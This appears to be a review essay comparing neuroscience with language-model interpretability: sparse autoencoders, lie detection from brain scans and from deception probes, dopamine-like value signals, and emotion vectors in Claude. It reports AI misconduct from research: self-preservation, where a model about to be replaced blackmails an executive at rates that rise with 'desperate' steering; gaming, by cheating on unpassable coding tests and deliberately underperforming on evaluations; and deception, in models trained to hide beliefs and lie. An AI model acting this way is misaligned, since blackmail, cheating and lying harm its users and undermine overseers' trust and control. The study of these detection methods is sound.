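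On real activations, including those from the same layer of Gemma that Lepori and colleagues studied, SAEs with partly random components nearly matched ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for descriptions and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. But the most successful of these baselines could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to a true feature. By comparison, two random directions in a layer with 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the directions fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning them does help.

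A separate problem is that the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. The SAEs shared about 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than the list of features the model uses.

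Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement is less damaging than it appears from the 30 percent figure. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Many of the others come from small groups of dimensions that every SAE finds, but that each SAE splits into different features.

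### Whether agreement with cortex settles either doubt

Agreement with the brain can't by itself rule out the random-network explanation. An SAE trained on a random network might have one feature for the word "beach" and another for "street", and an encoding model could give both a large weight in an area that responds to places. The random baselines of Guo and colleagues don't address this, because they are random selections of features from a trained model. A direct test would train an SAE on a randomized copy of the model, then label and fit its features the same way. Some evidence suggests that word detectors would do worse. At layer 24, the features that GPT-4 classed as lexical had a correlation of only 0.019 with the brain data, but they made up just 11 percent of the features.

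A brain score is also a poor way to choose between two SAEs. Suppose one has features for "cities" and "countries", and another divides the same information into "places in Europe" and "places elsewhere". A voxel that responds equally to all of these places fits the sum of either pair, so both SAEs predict it perfectly. Lepori and colleagues found the same features useful in all eight brains, but every encoding model used the same set of candidate features. Another SAE might have produced a different set that was just as consistent. The general features they found probably depend less on the choice of SAE than most, since SAEs recover common features best. Antonello and colleagues offer a way to check by comparing encoding models built from two different language models. Their descriptions worked better for voxels where the two encoding models agreed.

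Relying on human judgment further weakens the evidence. Guo and colleagues sorted features into categories that neuroscientists had already used to map the cortex, so some of the agreement between the model and the cortex may come from this shared vocabulary. When the students agree on a label, they have read the examples alike, but they could both be wrong about what the feature responds to. However, nobody chose where in the brain a feature would predict activity. If features labelled "spatial" predict activity in the areas that respond to places, the label probably describes something in the stories that both systems represent. This supports a representational claim about broad categories of meaning.

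Only interventions on the model can show whether it uses a feature. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) took three models that process video, sound and text and removed features that predicted brain responses. This reduced brain prediction more than removing other, equally active features did, which is expected because the removed features were chosen for predicting brain responses. One of the three models also lost 9.6 percentage points on a benchmark of questions about images and sound. This result is more informative because it shows that, in that model, features that predict brain responses also contribute to answering questions. The experiment doesn't test whether the features' labels are correct, since accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if every label had been wrong.

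## Lie detection from brain scans and from model activations

People are poor at spotting lies. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* puts their success rate with strangers at about 54 percent, and police officers and judges do no better. Neuroscientists have looked for signs of lying in brain scans since about 2001, and AI researchers have more recently done the same with language model activations. Both groups look for patterns that distinguish known lies from honest answers and hope that the patterns hold for lies nobody has labelled.

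### Lies in the scanner

Most of the brain research starts from the idea that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. A liar has to remember the truth, avoid saying it and invent something believable. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* cites a large meta-analysis in which lying increased activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and self-control. The increase appeared whether or not an experimenter had told people to lie.

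The company Cephos sold a test based on such findings. In the studies behind it, people typically "stole" a ring or a watch, answered questions about it in the scanner, and earned a small payment if they hid the theft. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) records that the company's founder, Steven Laken, put the accuracy of this research at 86 to 97 percent but conceded that it fell to 71 percent in a 2009 study of a mock sabotage. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), accuracy for individual participants fell from 100 to 33 percent when they tried to defeat the test.

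Semrau was a psychologist on trial for overbilling public health insurers, and he took the Cephos test to show he had acted in good faith. He passed a scan about billing codes but failed one about another type of charge. Laken blamed fatigue and repeated the second test with shorter questions, and Semrau passed. The trial court refused to admit the results, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion and the conviction.

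Stranch, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, gave several reasons. Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was 63, while the studies had tested people aged 18 to 50. No study appeared to have used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two. The prosecution had no chance to take part in the testing. The result also covered all his answers together, so he could have lied on some questions and still passed. More basically, only Semrau knew whether he was lying, so nobody could check the result. According to *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a Maryland judge refused similar evidence in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept the method.

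### From a signal back to a lie

Laken's report on the failed scan claimed that a positive result was "only accurate 6 percent of the time", based on a study in which the test had recognized only 6 percent of truthful people as truthful. A statistician told the court that this was mathematically wrong. The accuracy of a positive result is the share of people failing the test who are lying, not the share of truthful people who pass. If half of those tested were lying, and the test failed every liar and 94 percent of truthful people, 100 of every 194 failures, or 52 percent, would come from liars.

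The share of a lie detector's alarms that are correct falls sharply when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 answers contain 100 lies. A detector that catches 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest answers would catch 95 of those lies and flag 4,995 honest answers. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 percent, would be correct. A flagged answer would still be nearly 19 times as likely to be a lie as an answer picked at random, which is useful for choosing answers to examine more closely. For about half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only 0.1 percent of honest answers while still catching 95 percent of lies.

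The false alarm rate depends on what honest people are doing in the scanner. Experiments measure how often a brain area is active when people lie, but lie detection requires the probability that someone is lying when the area is active. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference". To test how informative it is, he searched a database of 3,222 comparisons for activity around Broca's area, which neuroscientists associate with language. The area was active in 19 percent of language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8 percent of the others (199 of 2,353). By Bayes' rule, activity there raises the probability that a task involves language from 0.50 to only 0.69. Smaller regions were more selective, with activity multiplying the odds by 4.5 in a cube 4 millimetres wide but by only 1.7 in one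 40 millimetres wide.

Prefrontal activity is weak evidence of a lie because many honest answers also take effort. Suppose the activity appears in 80 percent of lies and 20 percent of easy honest answers, such as saying whether today is Tuesday. If lies and honest answers are equally common, the probability of a lie given the activity is 0.80. But a truthful person trying to remember why they chose a billing code years ago also has to concentrate. If 70 percent of such answers produce the activity, the probability falls to 0.53.

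### How researchers train a deception probe

AI researchers use a similar design. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and then write the same factual statement into its reply in both cases. They record the activations for each token at one layer but leave out the last five tokens, which would reveal whether the statement is true. They then fit a logistic regression:

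$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is a token's activation vector, and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best distinguish the two instructions. Researchers score a new answer by averaging the scores of its tokens. They usually set the threshold to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests. The model produces no lies of its own during this training, because the researchers write its replies and vary only the instruction.

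Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, nevertheless got impressive results with this method in 2025. In one test, a model acting as a trading bot could trade on an illegal tip and then answered questions from its boss. In others, it played deceptive characters or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses these datasets. The researchers had a language model label the answers and dropped those it labelled ambiguous, which a detector in real use would also have to judge.

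The Apollo team also reported catching at least 96 percent of lies with 1 percent false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed when lies are rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9 percent of cases when it flagged 1 percent of neutral turns. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 2 percent of alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed Gemini's transcripts, so the probe could only have detected something in the text that GLM represents, not Gemini's intentions.

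### Role-play, obedience and wording

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to test what eight probes from earlier work actually detect. Three models gave 8,916 answers to questions, both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant.

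Most of the probes separated the two kinds of answer well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it. For example, when the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the reply was either (13) or [11]. The table shows the AUROC of four earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

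| Training data | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Short role-plays with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

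A score of 0.032 means the probe nearly always rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. In its training data, the honest answers were presumably also the ones that did what the model is supposed to do. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this confound by including examples in which following the instructions meant giving a wrong answer. Their probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

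In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the failure of some truth probes also seems to come from their training examples. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero when it deceived. Probes trained on both kinds of cases scored 1.000, even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely every time. When a model is honest, the true answer is the same as the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest cases cannot learn to tell them apart.

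A probe can also respond to wording rather than to lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In one part, models deny knowing answers that they have been shown to know, so a lie and an honest reply can both be "I do not know the answer." Directions derived from deceptive role-play mostly tracked the words of the denial. When the words were the same, these directions did no better than random ones on two of the models. The researchers then derived a direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. Even with identical wording, this direction distinguished lies from honest replies in two models, barely did so in a third, and failed in the fourth. In a stricter test across the benchmark that allowed 1 percent false alarms, none of six detectors caught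 half the lies on any model.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest giving up on a universal detector. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best general one 0.721, while the best targeted probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset where pressure leads models to contradict facts they know. But they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, which favors probes that did well by chance, so 0.797 is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that people can choose a good probe in advance if they know what kind of deception to expect.

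### Lies on instruction, by choice and from training

In many scanner studies, people lie because the experimenter told them to, so the scan may partly show how they follow instructions. One study avoided this by having people guess where a coin would appear on a screen. They guessed by moving a hand inside a drawer and afterwards reported whether they had been right. According to *Right inferior frontal gyrus activation as a neural marker of successful lying*, hidden cameras in the drawers recorded the hands, so the experimenters could identify each lie without having asked anyone to lie. Lying was associated with more activity in part of the left frontal lobe.

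*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) made a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. For spontaneous lies, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98.0 percent on instructed ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 89.3 percent on spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4 percent for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies. In this model, instructed lies are therefore a usable substitute for spontaneous ones when training a probe to judge only whether an answer is a lie. They were a poor substitute when the probe also had to distinguish invented facts from omissions, since it identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications.

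Lies that models were trained to tell were harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on ordinary instructed lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. The "Did you lie?" probe's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To test whether the training caused these drops, they also used instructions alone, without fine-tuning, to make models hide the belief about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe still did little better than chance, so training doesn't explain its failure on this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably did cause its drop.

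A language model that judged both the hidden reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It scored this high partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the secret. Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable ones, but that comparison used only lies the models were instructed to tell.

### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

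A probe can detect a lie correctly without finding what causes it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model had instructions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's score into features:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $d_i$ is its direction. One ranking ordered the features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how well a feature's direction matches the probe. Another ordered them by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on each one. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and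 removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

Some of this gap comes from the ranking method, since a feature can closely match the probe's direction but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the top 16 features flipped 17.6 percent of answers instead of 6.1 percent. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct.

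Luikham found a similar split between detection and control. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous lies scored 53 percent, barely above guessing. Steering against the instructed direction from that token turned about 97 percent of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. Random directions of the same size did so for 35 percent, so part of the effect was not specific to the instructed direction.

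### What AI researchers learned from the fMRI record

Both fields ran into the same problems.

| Problem | Brain scans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | People lied because the experimenter told them to | Instructions told the model to be deceptive |
| Signals that accompany lies | Mental effort | Role-play, obedience, wording |
| Awareness of the test | Activity during lies changed when people thought a lie detector was on | Some models recognize the scenarios as tests |

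The result on awareness in people comes from *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, in which participants committed a mock theft and then believed that a lie detector was on for only part of the questioning.

AI researchers repeated the mistake with training examples despite old warnings. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 90 percent accuracy on arguments that models wrote when asked to defend a wrong answer. The paper acknowledges the gap between such experiments and real deception, citing a 2008 critique of lie detection in people. But AI researchers found their errors faster. Companies were already selling brain-based tests when *Lying in the scanner* showed how easily people could defeat them. In contrast, other AI groups had tested the Apollo probes on new kinds of lies and corrected the threshold within about a year and a half.

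It is much easier to check what a lie detector responds to in a model than in a person. Researchers can place a true and a false answer after the same instruction, use the same sentence as a lie in one context and an honest reply in another, or remove the features a probe relies on. Al Zami and colleagues also ran the original model on the transcripts of a second model, a version trained to lie. If a detector separates the lies equally well in both, it is responding to the text and not to anything the second model learned. Researchers can't make this comparison for Semrau, because they have no copy of him from before the billing began to scan while it reads his answers.

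AI researchers have done less to apply the lesson about people who try to beat the test. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, and they consider such training an important next step.

### What would count as a lie

These experiments usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, which assumes that a model has beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can yet label examples as honest or deceptive with enough confidence. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks.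 A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the dog than the poker player.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one honesty benchmark scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who falsely assures the president that classified documents are safe. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, but the model wrote stage directions about its posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing fiction. An instruction may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. If Gemini believed the instruction, it was mistaken about its identity but not lying.

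One reply is to leave intentions out of the definition. Von Klinski and colleagues compare a model's answers with those it gives as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer can harm a user whether or not the model was playing a part. Catching such answers is a reasonable aim for a monitor, but a definition without intentions counts actors as liars. It also misses people who deceive by telling the truth because they expect the listener not to believe it, a tactic that *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* examines with brain scans.

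Cooney and colleagues instead test whether a supposed belief affects other tasks. They asked the models with a secret about the user's gender to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. One model that denied knowing the user's gender used the feminine endings. Across many such tasks, versions built on the newer of the two base models acted on the secret belief 78 percent of the time. This is good evidence for something that works like a belief, whether or not it is one. However, the method can verify a hidden belief only if the model reveals it somewhere, so a lie that a model kept up in every setting would never enter the test set.

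How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues think a probe could still help auditors decide where to look, even if it responds to general misbehavior. They consider current methods far too unreliable to establish, for example, with 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and checking whether the deception changes too. In the trading scenario, researchers could tell the model that its boss already knows about the tip. A model that lies to hide the tip from its boss would then have no reason to lie, while one that is playing a dishonest trader, or has simply learned to deny such things, might lie anyway.

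## Reward and emotion signals: dopamine neurons and language models

A strategic liar expects to gain something from the lie, so a signal of what a system expects to gain would be useful evidence about its goals. The best-understood signal of this kind in the brain comes from dopamine neurons, a small group of cells in the midbrain. AI researchers have looked for similar signals in language models, and for representations of emotions that might influence what a model does.

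### How a cue comes to predict juice

The theory of these neurons draws on reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward it can expect in each situation $s$. When one situation gives way to the next, it calculates the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the program has just received, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the new situation and $V(s_t)$ is the value of the old one. The constant $\gamma$, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A positive error means things went better than expected. The program then adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns.

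Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at 0. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the errors change like this:

| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
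| After many, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in macaques follow this pattern. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how the neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual cue predicted the juice, they fired in response to the cue instead of the juice, and they fired less than usual if the juice didn't arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80 percent of recorded neurons behaved this way.

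A stricter test, called blocking, separates prediction error from simple pairing. Experimenters teach an animal that one cue predicts juice, then add a second cue and give juice after both. Because the animal already fully expects the juice, there is no prediction error, so the second cue should gain no value however often juice follows it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons fit this prediction. When the second cue appeared alone, they did not react if no juice came, but they fired as they would to a surprise when juice did come.

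These recordings could not show that the signal causes learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the evidence as largely correlational until optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light so that researchers can switch them on or off at precise moments. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) reports that using light to copy the natural burst, which lasts about 200 milliseconds, was enough to reinforce an action in mice. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Some of the mice kept pressing even when they also got a shock to the feet. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation over one followed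 by juice alone within 20 to 25 repetitions.

Researchers still disagree about what animals learn from the burst. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated the neurons while rats learned which events follow which. The rats learned the connections, but the cues did not gain value of their own, which they should have done under the formula. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine responses reflect prediction error only partly. The prediction error theory is among the best supported in neuroscience, but it doesn't explain everything dopamine does.

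### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains why this view fitted addiction badly. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts would enjoy each dose more and could take less, but this is not what happens.

To measure pleasure separately, researchers recorded animals' immediate reactions to a taste, such as licking their lips. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* concludes from such work that "liking" depends on a few small areas called hedonic hotspots, whereas "wanting" depends on the much larger dopamine system. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports experiments that separated the two with an opioid drug. Researchers injected the drug at many sites in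 the shell of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. Injections at every site made the animals eat two to eight times as much as usual, but only injections in a hotspot of about one cubic millimeter tripled their liking reactions to sugar. In another part of the shell, the drug reduced those reactions even though the animals still ate more.

A "reward signal" in a brain can mean expected reward, the error in that expectation, wanting, or liking. Researchers could tell these apart because they had measures that sometimes gave different results.

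### Value and dopamine neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the first two of these in models that solve mathematics and science problems. The reward was 1 if the model's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They trained a probe, a small non-linear network, to compute a value $V$ from the activations at one layer. The model gets no reward until it finishes its answer, so the error at each earlier token is $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. At the last token, the error is the reward minus $V$. Training minimized the sum of the squared errors.

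Xu and colleagues then tested the probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, to see whether the value predicted success. To find out how many activations the probe needed, they ranked its inputs by the total size of the weights attached to them and removed the lowest-ranked. The predictions stayed about as good with 99 percent of the inputs removed. They call the remaining inputs, which are positions in the residual stream's list of numbers, value neurons.

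The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.62 for question length. In the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues reported each score at the pruning level that worked best, which slightly favors their method. At the end of the answer, when the model could draw on all its reasoning, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

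In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues set 1 percent of the positions in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, or about 36 numbers per token. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
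| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Random positions are a weak control because they rarely include outliers, a problem the localizer studies also had. A later version of the paper therefore compares the value neurons with four kinds of unusually large or influential activations and weights. In layer 2, removing the most damaging of the four kinds lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. This makes outliers a less likely explanation in that layer. However, the paper doesn't make this comparison for layer 5, where the damage was greatest, and it still lists large activations as a possible confound.

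Even without outliers, a fall to 1.2 percent is hard to explain as the loss of a value signal. If the neurons carried only an estimate of success, removing them might make the model give up too early or stop checking its work, but it shouldn't lose nearly all its ability to do mathematics. The neurons probably carry other information that the model needs.

The same neurons tended to turn up in different tests. Xu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists of the top 1 percent from grade-school mathematics and from science questions had an overlap above 0.6, so about three quarters of each list was also on the other. The overlap expected by chance is 0.005. A base model's list overlapped with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning by 0.28 and 0.29, so this training did not create most of the signal. A probe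 trained on one mathematics benchmark also predicted success on another, with an AUROC of 0.69.

Some of the overlap may come from the selection method. The size of a probe's weights depends partly on how much each input varies, and inputs that vary a lot in mathematics questions probably also vary a lot in science questions. Training a probe for an unrelated property, such as the language of the question, would show how many of the same positions the method selects regardless of the property.

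The paper's "dopamine neurons" are positions whose activity follows the error instead of the value. In the first version, Xu and colleagues kept 50 positions per layer, looking for those whose activity was low when a model started with a high value and failed, and high when it started with a low value and succeeded. The activity of one of them, in a 14-billion-parameter model, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But they had chosen this position for having such a pattern, so examples that show the pattern are weak additional evidence that it follows the error.

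The later version trains a second probe to predict how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. Its predictions had a weak but useful rank correlation with the estimated changes, averaging 0.28 across the layers of one model. When three models wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and the probe picked one, they solved 72.3 percent of problems on average, compared with 66.1 percent for random picks and 67.3 percent for the best alternative method.

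Xu and colleagues also found that zeroing 20 percent of the value neurons changed the activity of a dopamine neuron more than zeroing random ones did. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. However, zeroing 1 percent was enough to ruin the smaller model's mathematics, so zeroing 20 percent would probably disturb many signals unrelated to reward.

### Whether value means more than confidence

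The setup of this experiment makes value nearly equivalent to confidence. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99999, so a model certain to succeed after 1,000 tokens would have a starting value of 0.99. The best possible estimate of value is therefore almost exactly the probability of a right answer. The two would differ noticeably only if some right answers earned a larger reward than others.

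The brain names don't add evidence either. The case for dopamine depends on the blocking test and on stimulation that changes what an animal does next time, and Xu and colleagues report neither for their neurons. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so a prediction error can't update them as $\alpha\delta_t$ updates $V$, although it could affect what the model writes later in the same answer. In the later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues say the names describe similar computational roles and do not establish "a biological correspondence".

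*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used a setting where success depends on a hidden rule instead of a correct answer. In 300 conversations, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy the rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player has discovered the rule, its next rewrite contains a word or mark that satisfies it. Jiang and colleagues ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and subtracted the model's average activations before the discovery from those after it. The resulting direction separated "before" from "after" for new rules with an AUROC above 0.95.

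This value axis also tracked the model's confidence on competition mathematics. Steering toward high value made the model predict more often that its answer would be right and correct itself less often, while steering toward low value did the opposite. So the axis affects the model's behavior, and steering along it has a more specific effect than zeroing value neurons.

To test whether the axis also represents preference, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a certain word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list with no correct answer. After training, the copies picked their word 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. The share of tests in which the preferred word had the highest value on the axis rose from 21 to 36 percent. The axis therefore responds to more than correctness, but it only weakly reflected a very strong preference.

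Steering gave a clearer separation. When Jiang and colleagues steered the activations for one word in the user's list toward the high end of the value axis, the original model did not choose that word more often. Steering along another direction, the "boundary axis", raised the rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. They made the boundary axis by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback. They suggest that it represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its current course. The effect is small, and the test covered only ten words and one small model. Still, the result resembles the separation of wanting from liking in one respect, since two measures that both looked like "reward" did different things.

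### Emotion vectors in Claude

Reward and emotion may be connected inside language models. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained models in a maze whose symbols had no meaning. The vector for punished moves aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively. The paper argues that the base model already had an estimate of how well things were going relative to its goals, and that reinforcement learning used this estimate.

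In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "desperate". For each word, they averaged the model's activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

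The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector is more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions along which the 171 vectors differed most and compared them with human ratings of the 45 emotions that both studies covered. The first direction correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. These two directions account for 41 percent of the variation among the vectors, so the comparison leaves out more than half of it.

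The comparison uses people's ratings of words, not brain recordings. Human writing alone could produce the match, because related words appear in similar contexts. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result surprising and expect that a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports a similar layout in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and attributes it to training text written by people who have emotions. The match supports a claim about how the model represents emotion concepts, but it is not evidence that the model produces emotions as a brain does.

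The emotion vectors also influence the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and rated each activity with Elo, the scoring system used in chess. Steering the words for an activity with the "blissful" vector raised its score by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77 percent with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activity had predicted preferences before steering. However, steering the words may change what the activity seems to be, and a person would also be less keen to format a table if the request sounded hostile.

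Two safety tests avoid this difficulty because the researchers steered the model throughout the task. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it is asked to write code for tests that no honest solution can pass, and it can either admit this or cheat. The table shows how often an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in one scenario. The researchers used that version because the final one too often recognized that it was being tested.

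| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or toward "calm" | 0% |

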